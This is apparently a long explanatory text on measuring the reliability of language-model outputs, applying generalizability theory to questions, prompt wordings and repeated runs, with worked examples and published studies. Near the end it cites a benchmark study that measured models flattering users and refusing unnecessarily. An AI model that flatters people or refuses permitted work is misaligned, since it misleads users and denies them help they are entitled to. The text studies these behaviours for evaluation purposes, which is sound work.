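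Yagubyan takes this average to mean that about one verdict in seven would change in a new run. This estimate is too low, because the earlier verdict may have been in the minority. If a judge prefers one answer in 80% of runs and the other in 20%, the flip rate is 20%, but two runs disagree 32% of the time. Some flips may also come from the order of the answers rather than random sampling, since the order changed at random between trials and GPT-4o-mini tended to favour whichever answer came first.

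The scores from 1 to 10 had ICCs of 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini, which Yagubyan describes as poor to moderate and moderate to good, respectively. Repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of only about 0.6 points, but the ICCs were modest partly because nearly all the answers were good. Their average scores were 9.3 and 9.4, which left little variance between answers. A standard deviation of 0.6 is still large compared with the average difference between the two competing answers, which was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, so a single pair of scores is not enough to tell which answer is better.

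Newer models can be far more consistent, depending on what they score. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 rate 18 simulated Japanese-language counselling sessions. Each model scored every transcript three times on five scales, each from 1 to 5. The intraclass correlations (ICCs) for single runs ranged from .33 to .96.

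All four models had ICCs between .90 and .95 on partnership, which is how far the counsellor worked with the client as an equal. Their ICCs were between .33 and .66 on "softening sustain talk", which is handling a client's arguments against change without strengthening them. Restricted spread again explains at least part of the difference. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, average scores for the three types of counsellor ranged from 1.5 to 4.4 on partnership, but only from 4.4 to 4.8 on softening sustain talk. The simulated clients put up little resistance, so the counsellors had little sustain talk to soften.

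Kiuchi and colleagues also compared the models' scores with those of 15 counselling experts. GPT-5.5's partnership scores were highly repeatable but averaged about three quarters of a point higher than the experts' scores. All four models also rated overall quality more than a point higher than the experts did. Each model's preference for polite, orderly conversations may have been stable, which would make it part of the true score.

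### One correct try and many

Variation between runs also affects comparisons of accuracy. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine small open models on mathematics with 20 seeds. It reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points in accuracy, with the most variation on two competition tests of 30 and 40 questions. On the shorter test, one extra correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points.

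The top of that range seems too high to be a standard deviation. The standard deviation of a test score over independent runs is √(mean of p(1 − p) / number of questions), where p is the model's chance of answering a question correctly. On a 30-question test, this is at most about 9 points, when p is 50% for every question. The larger values may be gaps between the best and worst runs. But even 5 points is enough to reverse many comparisons between models. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that several published improvements to one small model were within the range of its own results under different seeds. They recommend averaging at least ten runs on tests this small.

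An average over runs still doesn't show whether a model fails on the same questions each time. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) highlights this difference. Users can learn to avoid or check the tasks that a model always fails, but they can't do this if it fails on different tasks each time.

Suppose three models are all 70% accurate on 100 questions. The first always gets the same 70 right, the second is the model from the worked example, and the third has a 70% chance of being right on each question.

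| | Agreement between two runs | ICC | Questions right four times in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same 70 right | 100% | 1 | 70% |
| 60 always right, 20 half the time, 20 never | 90% | 0.76 | 61% |
| 70% chance on every question | 58% | 0 | 24% |

Requiring several correct answers in a row reveals differences that ordinary accuracy misses. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, applied this idea to 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family, their average fell to 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five scored 100% when one success among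 several tries was enough, so they could solve every family, but not dependably.

The drop of about 11 points measures more than variation between runs. A model may answer one variant correctly every time and another incorrectly every time, which lowers the consistent score even though repeats of the same prompt agree. Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, so the gap would probably be smaller on easy questions chosen without that filter. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so the result may not apply to questions about dates and names.

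### Why temperature zero does not settle the matter

Setting the temperature to 0 reduces the variation between runs but does not always remove it. When Yagubyan repeated the comparisons at this setting, flip rates fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to computational differences. Changes in the order of the answers could also have caused some of them, so the experiment is weak evidence for Yagubyan's explanation.

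Computational differences do arise, however, because a computer stores numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which it adds them can change the total. Suppose it keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it works from left to right, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 twice and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it rounds 1,008 up to 1,010. Graphics processors split the long sums inside a language model into parts, and how they combine the parts can depend on the chip, the software and, as Thinking Machines Lab found, the number of requests in the batch.

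Rounding changes the answer only where two tokens are nearly tied. This has more chances to happen in a long chain of reasoning than in a one-word answer, and one changed word early on can lead to a different conclusion.

Hardware can have a similar effect. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters and found that accuracy on the 30-question test differed by up to 8%. But their standard temperature was 0.8, so ordinary sampling may account for much of the difference.

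Even if the computation were perfectly repeatable, a model could give the same answer every time at temperature 0 and still be uncertain, because greedy decoding returns the most probable answer however small its lead. With probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% for the three years, two runs agree 46% of the time at temperature 1, 65% at temperature 0.5, and always at temperature 0. The model has the same information about the library in each case. Even if its probability were spread over dozens of dates and the most probable had only 4%, greedy decoding would return that date every time.

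Variation at temperature 0 is an equally poor guide to the model's uncertainty. It depends on how close the leading candidates' probabilities are, not on how high they are. A model with two nearly tied candidates at about 50% each may switch between them, whereas one whose top two candidates have 4% and 3% will probably never switch, although it is far less certain of the answer.

Top-p sampling can also hide variation, because it keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a chosen total probability. With a limit of 0.9, the value Hochlehnert and colleagues used for most of their tests, the year with a 10% probability would never appear, and agreement at temperature 1 would rise from 46% to 56%. Testers looking for fabrication should therefore sample at a temperature above zero, report the temperature and top-p limit, and compare agreement only between runs that used the same settings. At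 temperature 1 with no top-p limit, the share of runs that give each answer directly estimates the probability the model assigns to it.

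## Separating the effects of wording, sampling and question

Repeating an identical prompt cannot show how the model would have answered if the user had phrased the question differently. To find out, the tester has to try several wordings and run each one several times in the same experiment, and needs a theory that separates the effect of wording from the variation between runs.

### From one error term to several

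Generalizability theory replaces the single error term E of the classical equation with several terms, one for each source of error and one for each combination of sources. Most researchers trace the theory to *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*, a 1972 book by Lee Cronbach, Goldine Gleser, Harinder Nanda and Nageswari Rajaratnam, according to Brennan and Liao's *Generalizability Theory References* (2020). The four did most of the research in the 1960s, and three of them published the first article on the theory in 1963.

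Generalizability theory takes its calculations from analysis of variance (ANOVA), a much older method that splits the variation in a set of scores into parts with different causes. In *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, Brennan describes classical test theory and ANOVA as the theory's parents, but says the comparison is imperfect because neither supplied its conceptual framework. That framework centres on how well a score from a few acceptable conditions represents all the others.

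Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory: 1973–1980*, give an example from a study of 20 disaster survivors. Two interviewers questioned each survivor, and two raters scored the interviews for anxiety. The variance between survivors was 1.84, and the variance from particular pairings of survivor and interviewer was 1.82. Some survivors evidently seemed much more anxious with one interviewer than with the other.

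The published components imply that if two raters scored the same interviews, their scores would correlate at about 0.66. If both the interviewer and the rater changed, the correlation would be only 0.33. A researcher who checked only whether the raters agreed would therefore have thought the anxiety scores twice as reliable as they were. Repeating a prompt word for word is a similar check, because only the run changes, like the rater, while the wording stays fixed, like the interviewer.

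### A model for questions, wordings and runs

Suppose a tester has 100 questions about when various buildings opened. The tester puts each question into the same four templates, such as "When did X open?" and "What was X's opening date?", and sends every resulting prompt five times. This produces 2,000 answers, each of which scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Questions and wordings are crossed, and each combination of the two is a cell containing five runs. The model for a single score is

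Y = mean + question + wording + question×wording + run error.

The mean is the model's overall accuracy. The question effect is how far the model's accuracy on one question, averaged over every acceptable wording and run, is above or below the mean. The variance of this effect is large if the model can answer correctly for some dates but not others. The wording effect is how much one template raises or lowers accuracy on all the questions alike. For example, a clumsy template might lower it.

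The question×wording effect is an interaction, which arises when a template helps with some questions and hurts with others. For example, the only article about a library might use the phrase "opened its doors" when giving its opening date, 4 May 1911, and the model might produce that date only when the prompt resembles that phrase. Run error is the variation between answers to the same prompt. With right/wrong scores, its variance is the average of p(1 − p), as in the retest calculation, but p is now the chance of a correct answer in one cell.

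If a model fabricates a different wrong date in each run, correctness scoring treats all the dates alike, so the changes add nothing to run error. The fabrications instead increase the variance between questions, because that question scores much lower than others.

A tester looking for fabrication can score answers against one of the model's own answers instead of an answer key. The tester sends each question once, keeps the answer, and scores every later answer 1 if it has the same meaning and 0 if it does not. The average score for a question is the rate at which the model repeats its first answer, and the same analysis estimates how much that rate depends on the wording. A low average may partly reflect an unusual first answer, so the result applies to that answer and not to the question in general.

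### A worked G study

A generalizability study, or G study, is a pilot experiment that estimates the variance of each effect, called its variance component. The usual method starts from mean squares, which are variances of averages multiplied by the number of answers in each average.

In the example, suppose the model gets about 74% of the 2,000 answers right. Each question has an average score over 20 answers, and the variance of these 100 averages is 0.1125, so the mean square for questions is 20 × 0.1125 = 2.25. Each template has an average score over 500 answers, and the variance of these four averages is 0.0025, so the mean square for templates is 500 × 0.0025 = 1.25. For the interaction, the tester averages the five runs in each cell and removes the question and wording effects. The remaining variance is 0.05, so the mean square is 5 × 0.05 = 0.25. The mean square for runs is the average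 variance within cells, 0.05.

The variance of the question averages is not yet the question component. Even if all the questions were equally hard, luck would make some averages higher than others. With σ²(q), σ²(w), σ²(qw) and σ²(e) for the variances of question, wording, question×wording and run error, the expected mean squares are:

question: σ²(e) + 5σ²(qw) + 20σ²(q)

wording: σ²(e) + 5σ²(qw) + 500σ²(w)

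question×wording: σ²(e) + 5σ²(qw)

run: σ²(e)

The tester sets each of these equal to the observed mean square and solves them from the bottom up:

σ²(e) = 0.05

σ²(qw) = (0.25 − 0.05) / 5 = 0.04

σ²(w) = (1.25 − 0.25) / 500 = 0.002

σ²(q) = (2.25 − 0.25) / 20 = 0.10

As a check, the variance of the question averages should equal the question component plus the error that remains after averaging. This gives 0.10 + 0.04/4 + 0.05/20 = 0.1125, which matches the observed variance.

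| Source | Mean square | Variance component | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 2.25 | 0.10 | 52% |
| Wording | 1.25 | 0.002 | 1% |
| Question×wording | 0.25 | 0.04 | 21% |
| Run | 0.05 | 0.05 | 26% |
| Total | | 0.192 | 100% |

The components are easier to interpret as standard deviations, which are their square roots. The wording component corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points, so the templates produce fairly similar overall accuracies. The interaction has a standard deviation of 20 points, so the chance of a correct answer to any one question varies a great deal from template to template. These changes mostly cancel out across the 100 questions, so a tester who compared only the templates' overall accuracies might wrongly conclude that wording hardly matters.

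### What repeating one wording hides

Suppose the tester had used just one template and sent every prompt twice. The correlation between the two runs, across questions, is the variance they share divided by the variance of each. The question effect is the same in both runs, and so is the interaction, because the wording has not changed. The wording effect adds the same amount to every question's score and so doesn't affect the correlation. The result is

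(0.10 + 0.04) / (0.10 + 0.04 + 0.05) = 0.14 / 0.19 = 0.74.

If the second run uses a different template, the two runs share only the question effect, and the correlation falls to

0.10 / 0.19 = 0.53.

The first figure correctly estimates how consistently the model answers with that template. But 0.04 of the 0.14, or 29% of the apparently stable difference between questions, comes from the pairing of question and template. Repeating the same prompt more times would make the 0.14 more precise but would not separate the effect of the question from the effect of the pairing.

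The difference also appears in how often two scores disagree. The probability that two right/wrong scores for the same question differ is twice the variance of whatever changed between them. That is 2 × 0.05 = 10% for two runs of one template, and 2 × (0.05 + 0.04 + 0.002) = 18% for two different templates. If someone tested the model with one template and then released it to users with their own phrasing, its answers would switch between right and wrong nearly twice as often as the test predicted.

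### Universe scores and the two coefficients

Generalizability theory replaces the true score with the universe score, which is the average score over all the conditions the investigator would accept. In the example, a question's universe score is the model's chance of answering it correctly, averaged over every acceptable wording and run. Shavelson and Webb explain that the new name reflects how the same object can have different universe scores for investigators who accept different conditions.

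How much error a score contains depends on how the score is used. Suppose a clumsy template lowers accuracy by ten points on every question. If the tester wants to find the 20 questions that the model answers least dependably, the template does no harm, because the order of the questions stays the same. But if the tester plans to check every question with a success rate below 80%, the template adds some questions to the list.

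Relative error is the error in a question's position compared with the other questions. When all the questions use the same templates, it includes the interaction and run error but not the wording effect. Absolute error is the difference between a question's observed score and its universe score, and includes all three. For one run of one template, the variances are

relative error: 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.09

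absolute error: 0.002 + 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.092.

Relative and absolute error each have their own coefficient. The generalizability coefficient is the universe-score variance divided by the sum of the universe-score variance and the relative error variance. The index of dependability, written Φ, uses the absolute error variance instead. Brennan and the psychometrician Michael Kane published the index in 1977 for mastery tests, which compare each examinee with a fixed standard rather than with other examinees.

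For a single answer, the generalizability coefficient is 0.10/0.19 = 0.53, the same as the correlation between runs of different templates, and the index is 0.10/0.192 = 0.52. Averaging all 20 answers to a question divides the interaction variance by the four wordings and the run variance by all 20 answers, which reduces the relative error to 0.04/4 + 0.05/20 = 0.0125. The absolute error also includes 0.002/4 and comes to 0.013. The generalizability coefficient rises to 0.89 and the index to 0.88.

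The generalizability coefficient and the index of dependability are close here only because the templates have similar overall accuracies. In Brennan's essay example, the index of dependability is lower (0.68 versus 0.74) because some topics are harder than others and some raters are stricter.

The coefficients are identical if each question has its own paraphrases instead of shared templates. The wordings are then nested within questions, so the experiment can't separate the wording effect from the interaction between wording and question. Both effects change a question's position relative to the others, because a question that happens to get clumsy paraphrases falls below one that gets clear ones. A tester who writes separate paraphrases for each question should therefore count all of the wording variance as error, however the scores will be used.

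### Ways to estimate the components

A short program can solve the mean-square equations, which require only arithmetic. AIMS Foundations' *Source code for torch_measure.metrics.generalizability* (2026) uses the same equations for "subjects" crossed with "items", with repeated trials in each cell, so a tester could enter questions as the subjects and wordings as the items. The program stops with an error if any cell is empty, which could easily happen if the model always refuses to answer one of the prompts.

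A mixed model handles missing data better than mean squares do. It treats questions, wordings and their combinations as random draws from larger populations and estimates the variance of each population directly. The usual method is restricted maximum likelihood (REML), which finds the variances that make the observed scores most probable, after correcting for the fact that the mean is estimated from the same data. If every cell has the same number of runs and the mean squares give no negative variance estimates, REML gives the same estimates.

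Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, uses REML through lme4, a package for the programming language R. Items and prompt wordings are random in this model. The language model and the temperature are fixed, because researchers choose them deliberately. For the worked example, the lme4 formula would be

score ~ 1 + (1|question) + (1|wording) + (1|question:wording).

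This formula treats the scores as continuous and gives run error the same variance in every cell. Right/wrong scores break both assumptions, since they take only two values and p(1 − p) differs from cell to cell. The estimates can still be useful averages, but they describe no particular question. A logistic model is designed for right/wrong scores. It adds up the effects on the scale of log-odds,

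log[p / (1 − p)] = mean + question + wording + question×wording,

and then converts the total into a probability. It has no separate term for run error, because p already determines how much the scores vary from run to run.

*New Report*, a 2026 summary from the US standards agency NIST, recommends this family of statistical models for AI tests and gives an example of what they add to an average score. A group of language models scored about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems, one about reading small tables and the other about judging whether arguments are valid. On the table problems, the language models were more consistent when they repeated a question but varied more from one question to another than they did on the argument problems. The average scores do not show this difference.

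Bayesian versions also require a prior, a statement of which values are plausible before anyone sees the data. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute that fits such models. The software partly pools the data, moving an estimate based on few answers towards the average for similar questions. Luettgau and colleagues recommend the method for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, where conventional statistics become unreliable, but the tester has to choose the priors and check that the software has found a stable solution.

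Another advantage of the Bayesian approach is that it gives a range for the coefficients as well as the components. *Knowledge without Wisdom* draws many plausible sets of components from the fitted model and calculates the coefficients from each set. The spread of the results shows the uncertainty in each coefficient, which a calculation from one best estimate of each component would leave out.

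### Where the estimates go wrong

With only one run per cell, the interaction can't be separated from run error. In the worked example, the tester would find a combined variance of 0.09 but couldn't tell whether the wordings or the random draws had caused it. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of benchmarks that use language models as judges, avoids this by collecting three repeats for each combination of system, item and judge.

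In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) ran each prompt only once. They altered the questions in eight benchmarks by paraphrasing them or adding typos, stray characters or personas, and attributed all the variation within each question to these alterations. By this measure, the alterations accounted for up to half of a model's variance. They acknowledge that their figures are upper bounds, because some of the variation could come from sampling. The same calculation on the worked example would attribute 0.092/0.192, or 48%, of the variance to wording, although the wording effect and the interaction together account for only 22%. The bound is probably much closer to the true value for Claude Opus 4.5, which they ran at a temperature of 0, than it would be for a model with ordinary sampling.

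Having too few wordings is harder to notice, because 2,000 answers look like plenty of data. But the wording component depends on just four averages. Shavelson and Webb call the estimation of variance components the theory's "Achilles heel", and give a formula for the sampling variance of an estimate:

(2 / c²) × sum of (MS² / df).

The sum covers the mean squares (MS) used in the estimate, c is the number the tester divided by, and df is the degrees of freedom, the number of independent comparisons behind each mean square. The wording mean square has only 3 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of templates, while the interaction has 297. For the wording component, the formula gives

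(2 / 500²) × (1.25²/3 + 0.25²/297) = 0.0000042,

and the standard error is the square root, 0.002. That is as large as the estimate itself. A rough 95% interval runs from 0.0003 to 0.034, so the standard deviation between templates could be anything from about 2 to 18 percentage points. The question component is much more secure, at 0.10 with a standard error of 0.016. These figures assume normally distributed effects, so they are only approximate for right/wrong scores.

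Resampling the data may not reveal this problem. The AIMS Foundations program calculates its intervals by resampling subjects while keeping the items fixed. If the questions are the subjects and the wordings are the items, every resample contains the same four templates, so the interval leaves out the uncertainty from having chosen those four. *Safety Under Scaffolding*, which resampled models in the same way, states that the upper end of its very wide interval applies only to its mix of four benchmarks.

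One bad template can also greatly inflate the variance attributed to wording. Messing tested several models on MMLU, a multiple-choice examination in many subjects, with five instruction templates. One template didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, so replies were longer and the software cut many of them off. Messing excluded this template because it changed the answer format. Without it, the terms involving wording made up 2.7% of the variance of the average score. Those terms would have made up 70% if Messing had kept the template and counted the unfinished replies as wrong. Recalculating the variance components without each template in turn is a simple way to find such a case.

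The equations sometimes give a negative estimate of a variance, although a variance cannot be negative. If the wording mean square in the example had been 0.15 instead of 1.25, the estimated wording component would have been (0.15 − 0.25)/500 = −0.0002. This usually happens by chance. If all templates were equally hard, the estimate would be negative in about three experiments out of five. A large negative value is more worrying, because it may mean that the model of the scores is wrong.

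Cronbach and colleagues suggested replacing a negative estimate with zero and using that zero in the remaining equations. Shavelson and Webb consider this reasonable but note that it biases the results, because it raises estimates that are too low and leaves alone those that are too high. The AIMS Foundations program also changes negative estimates to zero but calculates the other components from the original mean squares, so the two methods can give different answers for the same data. A Bayesian model rules out negative values in its prior, but with only four wordings, the choice of prior can strongly influence the estimate.

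The variance shares also depend on whether the analysis uses probabilities or log-odds, the scale of a logistic model. Suppose one template lowers the log-odds of a correct answer by 1 on every question. A question with a 50% chance of a correct answer falls to 27%, while one with a 98% chance falls only to 95%. There is no interaction on the log-odds scale, but an analysis of probabilities counts much of the difference between the 23-point and 3-point drops as question×wording variance. When Messing reanalysed the MMLU results on the log-odds scale, the share involving wording rose from 2.7% to 6.1%.

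The coefficients also differ. The log-odds version that Stanford AIMS Lab derives omits the randomness of individual answers, as if the tester could observe each probability directly. It can therefore be much higher than the coefficient for actual right/wrong scores, so the two are not comparable. Log-odds are better for finding out whether a template affects some questions more than their difficulty alone would explain. To predict how often a user will see a right answer turn into a wrong one, the tester needs components on the probability scale.

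## Choosing how many questions, wordings and runs to use

A decision study, or D study, uses the variance components from a pilot to predict how precise other designs would be, so the tester can compare them before paying for the model calls. The tester divides each error component by the number of conditions being averaged. Which components count as error depends on the aim. Differences between questions are the signal when the tester wants to find the questions a model answers least dependably, but a source of error when the tester wants to estimate the model's average accuracy.

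### Telling questions apart

Suppose the tester puts every question into the same W templates and runs each resulting prompt R times. The relative error variance is

σ²(qw)/W + σ²(e)/(W × R).

Averaging divides the run variance by the total number of calls, because every call is a new random draw. It divides the variance from the interaction between question and wording only by the number of wordings, because repeating a prompt reuses the same question and wording.

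The pilot in the worked example gave variance components of 0.10 for questions, 0.002 for wordings, 0.04 for the interaction and 0.05 for runs. Suppose the tester can make five calls per question. Running one wording five times gives an error variance of 0.04 + 0.05/5 = 0.05 and a generalizability coefficient of 0.10/0.15 = 0.67. Running five wordings once each lowers the error variance to 0.04/5 + 0.05/5 = 0.018 and raises the coefficient to 0.10/0.118 = 0.85.

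| Wordings | Runs of each | Calls per question | Relative error variance | Generalizability coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.090 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.050 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 0.0425 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.045 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.030 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.018 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 0.0125 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 0.0045 | 0.96 |

Repeating a single wording soon stops helping. Extra runs don't reduce the interaction variance of 0.04, so the coefficient can't rise above 0.10/0.14 = 0.71. Three calls with three different wordings give a higher coefficient than that. In this example, a coefficient of 0.80 takes four wordings, and 0.90 takes nine.

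For a fixed number of calls, using each wording only once gives the smallest error, but this assumes that new wordings are free. If someone has to write and check a separate paraphrase for every question, the paraphrase may cost much more than a call. The most economical number of runs per wording is then

R = √[(cost of a wording / cost of a call) × σ²(e)/σ²(qw)].

If writing a paraphrase costs as much as 20 calls, the best number of runs per paraphrase is √(20 × 0.05/0.04) = 5. Shared templates spread the cost of writing over all the questions, so one run per paraphrase is usually best again.

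The calculation also changes if the wording is fixed, as when an application always inserts the question into the same template. The model's average over other templates is then irrelevant, so the interaction becomes part of the universe score. Five runs of that template give a coefficient of 0.14/(0.14 + 0.01) = 0.93. The same five answers per question are therefore good evidence about this application but rather weak evidence about a chatbot whose users write their own questions.

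These coefficients describe how well the scores distinguish between questions across a whole set. Deciding how many samples to take to check one doubtful answer requires a different calculation.

### Estimating average accuracy

Now suppose the tester wants to know how accurate the model is on questions about opening dates in general. The 100 questions are only a sample, and another 100 might be easier, so the question component becomes error. The variance of the average over N questions is

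σ²(q)/N + σ²(w)/W + σ²(qw)/(N × W) + σ²(e)/(N × W × R).

With 500 calls to spend, the tester could choose any of these designs:

| Design | Standard error of average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100 questions, one template, five runs | 5.9 points |
| 500 questions, one template, one run | 4.9 points |
| 100 questions, five templates, one run of each | 4.0 points |
| 500 questions, 100 in each of five templates, one run | 2.8 points |

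The last design uses every question once, with a different 100 questions for each template. It gives the most precise average, but it can't show which questions the model answers inconsistently, because the model answers each one only once.

Adding questions usually reduces error the most. With 100 questions and five templates, doubling the number of questions would cut the error variance by 37%, compared with 18% for doubling the templates and 3% for doubling the runs. But if the design has only one template, adding a second would reduce the error more than adding another 100 questions, although both would require 100 extra calls.

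The exception arises because all the questions share the template's effect, so adding questions doesn't average it out. The wording component was 1% of the variance of a single score in the pilot, but it makes up 57% of the error variance of the average in the first design in the table because the other components have shrunk.

A common way to put an error bar on a benchmark score is to divide the standard deviation of the question scores by √N. This leaves out the wording component. For the first design, a 95% interval calculated this way would contain the model's accuracy over all acceptable wordings and questions only about 80% of the time. With 2,000 questions and the same single template, the figure would fall to about 29%. Adding questions narrows the interval but leaves it centred on a score that the template may have shifted by several points.

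Messing found the same pattern in simulations where the 95% intervals ignored the effects of wording, judge and temperature. These intervals contained the target 45% of the time with 20 questions and 5% of the time with 2,000. Messing made the three omitted effects similar in size for this demonstration, so the figures are not typical.

On real data, the shortfall varied. In the November 2026 version of the paper, such intervals contained the target 91–93% of the time on MMLU and 78% of the time on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In an April version, the figure was only 49% for ratings of political answers on a scale from 1 to 5, where the choice of judge shifted the average.

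The question component doesn't add to the standard error if the tester cares only about the questions in the benchmark. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call performance on those questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on all similar questions "generalized accuracy". In the worked example, 100 questions in five templates give a standard error of 2.4 points for benchmark accuracy and 4.0 for generalized accuracy.

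Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, their intervals were wider for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark's questions without good evidence that they would differ on new ones. A tester who wants to say which model knows more science needs to estimate generalized accuracy, which requires many questions.

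Extra runs are still useful when a benchmark has no more questions. According to NIST's summary, more trials per question also narrow the interval for generalized accuracy. In the worked example, however, increasing the runs from one to five in a single template would cut the part of the error that depends on the questions by only 21%, while using five times as many questions would cut it by 80%. How much extra runs help depends on the task. In NIST's comparison of two reasoning tasks, extra runs would help more with the argument questions, which models answered less consistently, while a larger sample would help more with the table questions, which differed more from one another.

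Choosing questions by their labelled difficulty may not make the sample more representative. On GPQA-Diamond, the difficulty that the question writers assigned was only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models.

### Components from published experiments

The worked example uses invented components, but published experiments indicate what testers find in practice. In the first cases below, the main source of error was neither the question nor the wording.

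Messing took 36 prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark that covers hazards such as hate speech and self-harm, and collected 141 usable replies from four models. Three other models each judged whether every reply was safe, eight times for each combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures. The 50,760 judgements cost about $12.

About 44% of the variance in single judgements came from judges disagreeing about particular replies, and less than 5% came from the wording of the instruction. The judges accepted 94% of the replies as safe, and most of the disagreement concerned a few borderline cases. Differences in the judges' ability don't seem to explain the disagreement. When Messing repeated the analysis with three of the strongest models available, disagreement accounted for 61% of the variance, compared with 24% for the original three in the same check.

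The D study predicted that doubling the number of replies would reduce the error variance of the overall safety rate by 39%. Adding five runs would reduce it by less than 0.1%, while using a single judge would more than double it. Messing calculated that going from one judge, one wording and one run to three judges and three wordings would halve the standard error at nine times the cost. Using all three judges, five wordings and eight runs would cost 120 times as much as the simplest design and reduce the standard error by only another 3%.

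Judging errors can also affect tests for fabrication, because a model often decides whether two answers mean the same thing. If this judge treats "May 1911" and "4 May 1911" as different answers, the model being tested will look unstable however often the tester repeats the question. The pilot should use a second judge for at least some of the answers.

Messing gave three models 200 questions from MMLU, which has an answer key and so doesn't need a judge. Five instruction templates, three temperatures and eight runs of each combination produced 72,000 answers. In the November version, differences between questions account for 72% of the variance and wording accounts for 2.7%. A tester who had kept the faulty template would have put the wording share at 70% and added more templates, when it would have been better to repair that template and add questions.

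This also affects the savings that the paper reports. In the April version, Messing compared three ways of using the same number of calls. Asking each question three times wasted two thirds of the calls on repeats that hardly improved the estimate. Asking each question once worked better until all 200 questions had been used, after which further calls brought no gain. Using the remaining calls on other templates halved the error. The variance components in that version imply that wording caused about 80% of the error variance of a model's average when only one template was used. That is close to the effect of the faulty template, so much of the saving may have come from diluting its results with those of better templates. The saving would probably be smaller with a set of sound templates.

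Messing also tested whether variation between judgements is a sign of error, which is closer to the purpose of a fabrication check. Nine people had judged 50 answers about state institutions, deciding which country each answer favoured. Three models then judged the same answers with various wordings and temperatures. The models always agreed with the human majority on the third of answers where their judgements varied least, 79% of the time on the middle third, and 55% of the time on the third where they varied most.

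Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because when a model's judgements split evenly between two possible verdicts, about half will be correct whichever verdict is right. The stable judgements were all correct, which is more informative because a model can also give the same wrong verdict every time. With only about 17 answers in each third, this evidence is encouraging but limited.

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, studied a task where variety is welcome. They asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle, with 10 prompts and 100 runs of each. A program scored the ideas for originality and counted them. The sources of variance differed greatly between the two measures:

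| Source | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Model×prompt | 12% | 11% |
| Repeated runs | 11% | 34% |

The prompts changed how original the ideas were but had little effect on how many each model produced. Both measures came from the same replies, so one experiment can have quite different variance components for two measures.

The variance components also imply that, for ranking the models, running one prompt ten times instead of once raises the generalizability coefficient twice as much for the number of ideas as for originality. One run gives a coefficient of 0.64 for originality and 0.54 for the number of ideas, and ten runs give 0.76 and 0.78. Ten different prompts, run once each, give 0.95 and 0.92.

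The prompts behind the 36% share, however, included different instructions as well as paraphrases, so the figure does not measure sensitivity to paraphrasing. One prompt told the model that it was the most creative person on the planet, and another told it to avoid generic ideas, and both were meant to change the answers. Four other prompts made smaller changes, such as rewording the task or adding typing errors, and their originality scores were about the same as the original prompt's. A tester who used the 36% figure to choose the number of paraphrases would probably use far too many.

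### When a study has too few objects

A D study can't make up for a pilot with too few objects of measurement. *Safety Under Scaffolding* scored 60,112 answers from six models on four benchmarks of social bias, truthfulness, flattery of the user and unnecessary refusals. The models answered directly or through one of three scaffolds. One model lacked results for one benchmark, so the main generalizability analysis included only five models.

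The study's coefficient of 0.251 had an interval from 0 to 0.879 because five models are too few to show how much models differ, even though the thousands of answers gave a precise score for each combination of model, scaffold and benchmark. The result was also sensitive to small changes in the data. Leaving out the flattery benchmark raised the coefficient to 0.58, a method that could include the sixth model gave 0.37, and using the data before exclusions gave 0.

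Most of the error came from models ranking differently on different benchmarks, an interaction that made up about 59% of the variance. The D study predicted that a larger design with 8 scaffolds and 12 benchmarks would raise the coefficient from 0.251 to 0.51, almost entirely because it tripled the number of benchmarks. If all the error fell in proportion to the number of benchmarks, reaching 0.80 would take about 48 of them. But the interval around the 0.251 estimate is so wide that the number needed could be almost anything. Testing more models would be a better use of the next budget than adding benchmarks, because it would show whether the coefficient is really low.

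The study also shows that a factor can matter to users even when its share of the variance is small. The choice of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variance in individual results, compared with 15.1% for the benchmark. Yet one scaffold, which splits a task into parts and often removes the multiple-choice options, lowered the overall rate of safe answers by 7.3 percentage points. For one model on the truthfulness benchmark, the rate differed by 47.5 points between scaffolds. Large effects can have a small share because most of the variance in right/wrong data comes from individual answers.

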